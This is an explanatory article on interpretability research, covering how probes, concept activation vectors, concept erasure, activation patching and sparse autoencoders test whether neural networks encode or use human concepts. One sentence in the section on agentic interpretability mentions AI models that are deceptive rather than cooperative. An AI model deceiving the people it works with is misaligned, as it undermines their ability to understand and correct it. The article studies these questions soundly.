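# Which concepts learned models use, and whether training favours human ones

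## What does it mean for a model to have a concept?

A learned predictor is a model, usually a neural network, that a training procedure has fitted to data so that it predicts an output or the next observation. It might name the animal in a photograph, supply the next word of a text, or forecast planetary orbits. A model that forecasts orbits may or may not contain anything that works like gravity. Between input and output, these models compute long lists of numbers. Some of the numbers track things people have words for, such as the colour red or the sentiment of a film review, and others track patterns that nobody had named. Whether training favours human concepts is an empirical question, but answering it first requires saying what "concept" means, because researchers use the word for quite different things.

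### Inside a learned predictor

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, each later layer takes the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces the prediction. Training usually starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them over many examples to reduce the prediction error, but nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute.

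An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. If the layer has 1,000 neurons, the activation has 1,000 entries, and we can think of it as a vector, which is a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A single activation is not very informative, so researchers mostly study the model's representation, which is how the activations for many inputs are arranged relative to one another. For example, the activations for shoes might lie in one region and those for sweaters in another.

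Many different settings of a network's weights usually fit the same training data, because a network with one wide layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function (Freiesleben 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*), and networks often have more weights than training examples. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to arrive at some of these solutions rather than others, and it comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure.

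The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner must have such a bias. Averaged over all possible ways of sorting inputs into two classes, any learner gets 50 per cent of unseen examples right. A learner can therefore beat guessing on some problems only by favouring certain answers, and it loses as much accuracy on the problems where those answers are wrong. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, explain that learning still works because real data are far more regular than randomly drawn data, in the sense that a much shorter computer program can reproduce them, and neural networks favour regular answers too. Even untrained language models with random weights favoured simple continuations of number sequences. This explains why networks predict well but not which concepts they learn, since the argument does not show that what is simple for a network is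 also simple for a person.

### Groupings, hidden variables and directions

The simplest definition treats a concept as a grouping of inputs. The concept *metro* applies to the systems in Munich and London but not to a bus, and having learned it partly means being fairly good at telling which things it applies to. Freiesleben adds that someone who has a concept can also do things with it, as a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. Groupings are convenient because we can study them from outside, by looking at which inputs a model treats alike, but they are ambiguous. If the basketballs in a set of pictures are the only orange objects, the concept could be either *basketball* or *orange*.

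Statisticians tend to start from the data instead. A latent variable is a hidden quantity that one assumes in order to explain what one observes, and Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, define a concept as a latent variable with a limited set of values, such as the tense of a sentence or its topic. In their account the hidden variables z take their values first, and then the text so far, x, and the next word, y, follow with probabilities that depend on z:

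p(x, y) = Σ p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z), summing over all values of z.

A model can be right or wrong about the hidden variable, because the variable is part of the process that generated the data rather than part of the model. This assumes that the data really came from such a process.

The definition most common in work on the insides of networks is geometric. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the activation h(x) for an input x is approximately a sum,

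h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is the direction for one concept and each α measures how strongly that concept is present. Researchers call such a unit of information in a representation a feature. The activation for "Paris", to take an illustration from *How to track your tangent space* (2026), might be a sum of vectors for France, capital cities and art, with nothing for baseball.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3), the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), and the activation for "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5). We can test whether "dogs" is present by taking the dot product of the activation with the "dogs" vector. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 2.6 × 2.0 + 1.5 × (−0.3) = 4.75. For an activation that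 contains only "jump", the same calculation gives 0.66, so any threshold between the two numbers will detect "dogs" in the first activation and not in the second.

The stray 0.66 appears because the two vectors are not perpendicular. Someone who knows both vectors can remove it by reading along (1.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to "jump" and gives 3.78 when "dogs" is present and 0 when it is absent. So the best direction for reading a concept may differ from the direction that carries it. If a network has more concepts than dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, the leakage cannot be removed for all concepts at once.

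Plain sums also ignore word order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same activation. McCoy and colleagues avoid this by combining each word's vector with a vector for its position before adding. In their experiments, these sums could replace the representations of real networks with little change in behaviour. The researchers could also edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as if the lawyer had been the clever one.

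The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept has a direction, is false. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list several counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some concepts have directions, is well supported but nearly impossible to refute, because one can always treat a failed case as an exception. To make claims testable, Lee, Canby and colleagues recommend tying each one to a single model, a place inside it, a feature and a dataset.

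A network trained on records of the board game Othello shows why such care matters. When researchers used a linear method to read from the network's activations whether a square held a black or a white stone, they were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When they tested instead whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The activations represented the state of the board relative to whose turn it was, so a researcher who had tested only for black and white might have concluded that they barely represented the board.

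Some theory connects directions with hidden variables. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on next-word prediction produces activations that are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities, given the text, of each hidden variable's possible values. The main condition is that the text nearly determines those values. However, the proof concerns the layer just before the output, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues consider this mismatch an open problem.

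### Encoded, used, human

Finding a direction for a concept shows that the model *encodes* it, meaning that someone can read it off the activations. Showing that the model *uses* the concept also requires showing that changing it inside the model changes the output in the expected way. Freiesleben's test for whether a concept is *human* requires only that at least one person use it and be able to communicate effectively about it.

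Consider a network that separates photographs of sweaters from photographs of shoes, an example Freiesleben uses for a similar purpose. If one can read off its activations whether the photographer stood indoors, but altering that part of the activations never changes the answer, then the network encodes *indoors* without using it. Suppose the network also responds to some statistical pattern in the weave of knitwear, and altering this does flip the answer. Then the network uses the pattern, but it isn't a human concept, because people don't sort clothes by it or have a word for it. *Shoelaces* might be encoded, used and human. A human concept can also be missing from the model altogether. For example, people can sort sweaters by whether they were presents from an aunt, but photographs don't show this.

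The first gap, between what a model encodes and what it uses, is common in real models. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they encoded linguistic properties the task did not need. In controlled tests with artificial data, the networks encoded such properties well above chance even when the properties appeared in the data as random noise. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined how language models represent the relation between a category and its parent category. The relation could be read from linear directions in all four models. Those directions also had a fair influence on the words produced by two Llama models, but often only a weak influence in Qwen3 14B. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability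 Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that the same gap exists in brains. The category of a seen object can be decoded from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

A model cannot use information that its activations lack, but a particular method of reading those activations may well miss information that the model uses. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several disciplines understand representation, notes that calling a format "usable" always assumes something about what the user of the information can do. Using a linear reader makes one such assumption. If a later layer can pick up a circular arrangement, failing to find a straight direction is weak evidence about what that layer can use.

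Philosophers often count something as a representation only if it is used. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, observes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but is not a map *of* the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate. Freiesleben likewise requires that part of the network respond to the concept and that removing or altering that part affect the concept's role in the prediction. Machine-learning researchers use the word much more broadly, and many call any pattern of activity between input and output a representation. Much of the apparent disagreement about what models "represent" comes from this difference in definition.

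### Must a concept be one that people can describe?

In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that can be recognised in different contexts. Dogs and the colour red qualify, but so may something that no person has a description for, so a concept need not be interpretable by humans. They do not apply this view consistently, because they describe a feature as a model representation corresponding to a *human-interpretable* concept. They also acknowledge that most research looks for concepts people can readily understand.

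Many researchers include human understanding in the definition of a concept. According to Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, "concept" in that field usually means a notion that one can describe in natural language. Liu and colleagues also require each value of their latent variables to be a distinct attribute that humans can interpret. This is reasonable enough when the purpose is explanation, since an account of a model's decision explains little to users if it ends in something they can't understand.

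The narrower definition is a poor one for finding out what models learn, because it decides in advance that only human concepts count. It would exclude the pattern in the weave, however much the network's answers depended on it, and a search that starts from a list of human concepts with labelled examples will never find that pattern. The broader definition is imprecise, because "distinct" and "reusable" are matters of degree and almost any set of inputs has something in common. But it lets evidence decide whether a model's concepts are human ones, which seems to matter more.

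Which concepts count as human changes over time. *Smartphone* was not a human concept a hundred years ago. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes concepts that humans already understand from those they could understand given the right explanation, and models may learn some that people could understand but don't yet. It is also a mistake to assume too quickly that a model shares a human concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, discuss a neuron that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of texts. They would rather give what it represents a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in systematic ways that no one has yet worked out.

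### What depends on the answer

A model's faults are easier to describe and look for if it relies on concepts that people share. Freiesleben recounts the case of an image classifier that relied on gender to recognise aprons, associating them with women. Anyone can understand that fault, collect pictures of men in aprons and check whether a repair has worked. If the classifier had relied on a statistical texture with no name, the fault would be harder to notice and much harder to describe to the person meant to fix it. Shared concepts also make it easier to check whether a model meets requirements. Rules about privacy or safety are written in human terms, so checking a model against them means finding something inside the model that corresponds to those terms. This is why Lee and colleagues, in their review of vision models, treat understanding as the basis for both trust and verification.

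People could also adapt to the models. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue that language models should teach their users unfamiliar concepts in conversation, so that human understanding keeps up as the models improve. They concede that this suits cooperative models better than deceptive ones.

All these benefits require that the model use the shared concept. An engineer might decode the concept *pedestrian* from a driving system's activations with perfect accuracy, but would be trusting the car for the wrong reason if it brakes for something else that usually accompanies pedestrians.

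## How can one tell whether a model uses a named concept?

A named concept is one that a researcher chooses in advance, such as *noun* or *striped*, and can illustrate with labelled examples. The weakest tests give evidence only that a model encodes the concept, while in the strongest, researchers intervene on the model to find out whether it uses the concept.

### Reading a concept with a probe

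A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a concept from another model's activations, leaving that other model unchanged. Suppose the concept is part of speech. The researcher runs sentences through a language model, records the activation h for each word, and pairs it with the correct label z, such as noun or verb. A linear probe then computes

p(z | h) = softmax(Ah + b),

where the matrix A and the vector b hold the probe's weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts A and b to make the average of −log p(z | h) over the labelled words as small as possible, which rewards the probe for giving the correct label a high probability. The researcher then measures accuracy on new words and compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the commonest label.

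A probe may score highly because of what it learned in training rather than what the model represents. Activations usually preserve which word the model has just read, so a powerful probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun even if nothing else in the activation marks it as one. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about the input.

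Hewitt and Liang's check is a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. The word keeps that tag wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Nothing in the language model's training would lead it to encode these random tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

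They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only a tenth of a point better on the real task but far better at memorising, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on real parts of speech.

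Selectivity can also change which layer of a model appears to represent a concept better. Linear probes read parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may be only because probes can identify individual words more easily there.

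*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence but has the same random tag everywhere. The ideal solution to a control task is therefore pure memorisation, while the real task also requires context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that selectivity ranked probes wrongly. Its method, which prompts the language model itself for the tag, reached 74.5 per cent on random tags and so looked like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorised labels take many bits, so this measure reflects how hard the labels are to extract as well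 as how well the probe predicts them.

*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) uses "selectivity" differently, to mean the share of a neuron's statistical association that belongs to one concept rather than to the others on a list. In a network that predicted outcomes for emergency patients, under 1 per cent of neurons had a statistically significant association with a specific diagnosis. This too is evidence about what a network encodes rather than what it uses.

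### Concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) takes the model's output into account. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed it for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether *striped* matters for recognising zebras, a researcher collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and records the activations each set produces in one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

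The next step is to ask how the network's score for *zebra* would respond if the activation moved slightly along v. For a picture x with activation f(x), and with h_k as the score for class k, this is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h_k(f(x) + εv) − h_k(f(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of pictures of class k for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV = (number of pictures in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of pictures in class k).

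If S(x) is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8.

Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector repeatedly, typically 500 times with new random pictures each time, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer they discarded *dotted* by this test, although it had received a high score for zebras.

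They also tested the method on a task where they had a good idea of the right answer. They printed captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on data with different proportions of wrong captions. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers, and the TCAV scores closely followed this pattern. Fifty people tried to judge from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an answer, whether a network relied on the picture or the caption. They were right only 52 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

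In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a type of aneurysm a high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the TCAV result suggested a plausible cause. But S(x) measures the response to only a tiny step along v, and the TCAV score does not reflect how large that response is. The vector may also point partly towards something that merely accompanies the concept.

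### A model that decides by colour alone

For example, suppose a model is given red and blue squares and circles, with all four combinations equally common, and stores two numbers: c, which is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and s, which is 1 for squares and −1 for circles. It computes 2c and outputs yes if the result is positive. Shape doesn't affect the output, but a probe that reads s identifies shape with 100 per cent accuracy.

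We can test for use by copying one number at a time from a blue square into the model's run on a red circle:

| Activation | (c, s) | Output 2c | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, unchanged | (1, −1) | 2 | yes |
| With the blue square's shape | (1, 1) | 2 | yes |
| With the blue square's colour | (−1, −1) | −2 | no |

The answer reverses when the colour is swapped but stays the same when the shape is swapped. TCAV gives the same result if the vector for *square* is exactly (0, 1). The gradient of the output is (2, 0), so S = 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 for every input. But suppose the researcher's pictures of squares are mostly red, making the vector (0.1, 0.995). Then S = 0.2 for every input, and *square* gets a TCAV score of 1, the same as *red*. Using new random pictures would not correct this, because the error comes from the pictures of squares. Reporting the size of S would at least show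 that it is ten times larger for *red*.

Now suppose another model stores only c, and that in the available data 95 per cent of red things are squares and 95 per cent of blue things are circles. A shape probe can score 95 per cent by predicting "square" for everything red and "circle" for everything blue, although the model stores nothing about shape. A control task wouldn't reveal this, because the probe reads a single number and memorises nothing, but different test data would. The probe is always wrong on red circles and blue squares, and it scores 50 per cent on a set with all four combinations in equal numbers.

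Intervening on the model does not by itself solve this problem. The probe's "shape" direction is really the colour direction, so copying its value from a blue circle into a red square reverses the answer, as it would if the model used shape. Copying the value from a blue square into a red square is a better test. Both are squares, so the answer would stay the same if the model relied on shape, but it changes.

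### Removing a concept and measuring the damage

If a model uses a concept, removing the concept should make the model worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations, then deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label, a technique called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Finally, they passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured its accuracy.

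Because almost any deletion does some harm, the procedure includes two controls. One deletes the same number of random directions. If that does as much harm, there is no evidence that the property matters. The other adds the correct labels back as extra input and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss.

Before any deletion, BERT predicted words with about 94 per cent accuracy, because in this version of the experiment the words to be predicted were visible in the input. A probe could detect whether a word ended a phrase with 83.1 per cent accuracy, against 58.5 per cent for guessing, yet deleting this information left word prediction at 94.3 per cent. BERT therefore encoded phrase endings at the layer tested without using them there, though Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may use them. Deleting information about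 coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered word-prediction accuracy to 61.9 per cent, compared with 89.7 per cent after random deletion. Across the six properties they studied, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much deleting a property would reduce word-prediction accuracy.

Some of that damage came from the method. To delete grammatical relations, such as *subject of*, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. Accuracy fell to 7.1 per cent, but removing 738 random directions instead also lowered it, to 12.3 per cent. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, using two methods that remove about one direction per label. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent, first after they deleted the property, then after they deleted the same number of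 random directions.

| Method | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, the older method, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion in two of the three cases, so INLP could not establish that BERT used those properties. Both newer methods could, and they also give a much smaller estimate of the effect. Deleting grammatical relations lowers performance by about 7 points with LEACE, compared with an apparent drop of more than 85 with INLP.

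The colour example shows that a model can appear to pass both controls without using the named concept. The model stores only colour, and colour and shape agree 95 per cent of the time. Deleting "shape" deletes colour, and accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Deleting a random direction from a larger activation would do little harm, so the first control is satisfied. Restoring the correct shape labels lets the retrained output layer guess the colour and recover to 95 per cent, so the second control appears satisfied too. The only sign that the model never used shape is that accuracy remains 5 points below its original level.

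### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. With the usual loss functions, a linear probe's average loss on the examples with one label is never lower than its loss on their average activation, so if all labels share the same average, the probe gains nothing from the activation.

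Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, P keeps only the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that subtracting a concept's direction, as people do with steering vectors, is equivalent to this when the activations are already standardised.

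The edit is small enough to apply to every layer of a large model. The researchers worked from the first layer to the last, fitting each edit to the activations that the already edited layers produced. They measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For the language model LLaMA 7B, the error was 0.69 both before any edit and after deleting random directions, but 1.73 after erasing parts of speech. The same erasure raised Pythia 12B's error from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than predicting words from their frequency alone (2.66). A cruder erasure method raised LLaMA's error to 3.24, so using only that method would have more than doubled the estimated effect.

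The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. Erasing part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time hardly reduced prediction accuracy before layer 8 and reduced it most at layer 11. Probes, however, detect parts of speech best in earlier layers.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose squares have activations of −1 or 1, equally often, and circles always have 0. Both shapes average 0, so LEACE leaves the activations alone, but a later layer can detect squares perfectly by ignoring the sign. If the model's behaviour doesn't change after linear erasure, the model may still be using the concept in a nonlinear form. *LEACE* conjectures that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier would also destroy other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

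The averages also only need to match over the whole population. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this from the stricter requirement that they match among inputs with the same task label. Suppose a hiring model's activations are 1 for qualified women and unqualified men, and −1 for qualified men and unqualified women. If all four groups are equally large, women and men both average 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But among qualified applicants, a linear probe can predict gender without error.

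### Copying a concept from one input to another

Damaging part of a model can show that the part matters, but not what it does. A more specific test, activation patching, copies part of an activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains how to use this test to compare a network with an algorithm that people understand.

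The researcher writes down the algorithm, including the intermediate variable being tested, and picks two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base, but with the variable set to the value it would have on the source, and runs the network on the base with the matching part of its activation copied from the source. This is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If they agree for every possible intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it is a correct but simpler description of how the network reaches its answers.

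The result depends on which part one copies. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives two numbers, each 0 or 1, and answers yes only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose we guess that h₁ stores the first number. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, changing the first number to 1 should produce a yes. But copying h₁ = 0.60 from the source next to the base's h₂ = 0.94 gives only 1.54, so the network still answers no.

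The guess was wrong because each neuron mixes both numbers. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, and rotating the activation back gives one coordinate for each number. If we copy the first coordinate and then reapply the rotation, the activation becomes (0.60, 1.28), whose entries add up to 1.88, and the network answers yes.

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until copying the chosen coordinates produces the answers the algorithm predicts. Researchers originally had to choose how many coordinates a variable should occupy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies the method to the language model Alpaca, includes that number in the search.

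Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two tasks. In one, a small network received four items, w, x, y and z, and had to judge whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" were both true or both false. The search found two parts of the activation that behaved like these two equalities, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. The researchers could not break these parts down into representations of the individual items, so the network computed the two relations as intermediate steps.

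In the other task, a language model had to judge whether one sentence entailed a second that differed from it in a single word. The search again reached 100 per cent, this time for a variable that recorded whether one word entailed the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But this part of the activation consisted of two separate representations, one for each word, so the model had stored which two words it was comparing rather than the relation between them. A researcher can therefore get a perfect score with the wrong name, so it's worth checking whether smaller parts of the activation can be swapped independently. The score also doesn't show how a model would extend what it has learned to new tasks, which inductive bias probes measure.

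### When an intervention misleads

Copying only part of an activation can produce a combination that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie in a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin, so it lies outside the disc. They prove that this kind of copying eventually produces a point outside the natural region for nearly any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. Three widely used methods, including distributed alignment search, also moved activations away from their natural distribution in real networks.

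An edit that moves activations away from their natural values is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers. It is a serious problem if it triggers computations that never run on ordinary inputs, because the network may then give the predicted answer through those computations instead of its usual ones. Grant and colleagues stress that the same departure can matter for one claim and not for another. As a partial remedy, they add a penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, this reduced the departures without lowering the accuracy of the intervention.

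A related objection, which Grant and colleagues trace to Makelov and colleagues (2023), concerns directions that combine an ignored quantity with a dormant one. Suppose an activation has two entries, u and d. The entry u is 1 or −1 depending on the concept, but later layers ignore it. The entry d is 0 for every natural input, but any other value would change the answer. Copying the component along the diagonal, halfway between the two axes, from a source at (1, 0) into a base at (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The answer changes, so the model seems to use the concept, although copying only u or only d would not have changed the answer.

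Some of the developers of distributed alignment search published a reply in 2024. The 20-degree network suggests why the matter is complicated. Copying either of its neurons alone also fails to produce the right answer, yet the rotated coordinate represents the first number well. The diagonal direction is suspicious because d never varies on natural inputs. A researcher can check for this by measuring how much each part of a proposed direction varies on ordinary data.

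### Can any algorithm be matched to any network?

Distributed alignment search looks only for rotations, which are linear, so it can miss a concept stored in a form that no rotation can isolate. The hidden "square" in the example of −1, 0 and 1 suggests that a model might store a concept this way. More flexible alignment maps could find such concepts, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes trivial if the maps are unrestricted, because every algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to every network that solves it.

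Their proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs always produce different activations. It also assumes that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it, and that the network has enough neurons for the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, each activation uniquely identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can look up the algorithm's answer for that input and change the activation to one that produces this answer. The map then does all the relevant computation, much as a powerful probe can do the computation that one hoped to find in the model.

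The experiments found such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on Pythia language models that could not do the task because their weights were still random. In a model with 410 million weights, a map with eight layers worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, though the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000.

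Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the same model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear representations, though they cannot justify the inference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even they may learn part of the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do represent some things that way. Restricting the search to linear maps is therefore reasonable for language models, but it assumes that they store information linearly, and the test cannot confirm this because it depends on that assumption.

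Testing on new inputs is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear maps on names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy was low, which suggests that the maps had memorised particular names. But *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several different algorithms can match the same network, so even a match that holds on new inputs does not rule out a rival explanation that nobody has tested.

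### Where standards stand

Researchers have not yet agreed on a protocol. Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving and cite recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims. For a claim such as "this model uses shape", that means specifying the kind of map and the place in the model, and predicting the output for inputs in which shape and colour indicate different answers. Running the same search on a network with random weights is a useful baseline, because if the method finds the concept there too, the concept probably comes from the method rather than the trained model.

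Researchers have been slow to adopt even the simpler improvements. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP, and in some cases use it, but mention neither of the more precise alternatives. They recommend that every amnesic probing experiment include both the random-deletion and restored-label controls.

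## Can a model's own concepts be found without naming them first?

Probes, concept activation vectors and interchange interventions start with a concept a researcher has already named, so they won't find one that nobody has thought of. The alternative is to divide a model's activations into parts and then work out what each part responds to. Individual neurons are the most obvious parts to try, but for several years most researchers thought neurons were too muddled to be worth interpreting one by one.

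### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, which Cammarata revisits in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), is a neuron in an early image classifier called InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. For example, a network with two neurons can store three features by pointing their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A later layer that replaces negative numbers with zero gets 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first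 two features are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer recovers both features at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out to (0, 0), and the layer can't detect any of them.

The arrangement therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together, as with cat faces and car fronts. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret. In the example, the second neuron is positive for the second feature and negative for the third, although the two features may be unrelated. Real networks have thousands of neurons, and a space with that many dimensions can fit many more directions than dimensions if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular to one another.

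If this is how networks work, it is arbitrary which features share a neuron, because many other arrangements would have worked almost as well. Studying a single neuron therefore reveals very little, and researchers have to separate the features first.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second model that tries to do this unpacking. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns from the activations alone, without any labels. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two halves as

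z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first half, the encoder, turns the activation h into a much longer list z. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and leaves none negative. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from z. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of z is how much of that direction to add. Researchers call each direction and its entry a feature of the autoencoder. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the activations came from GPT-2, an early language model, and had 768 entries, while the dictionary had 16,384 features.

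Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total amount of the features used, and α sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by making the columns longer and the entries of z smaller.

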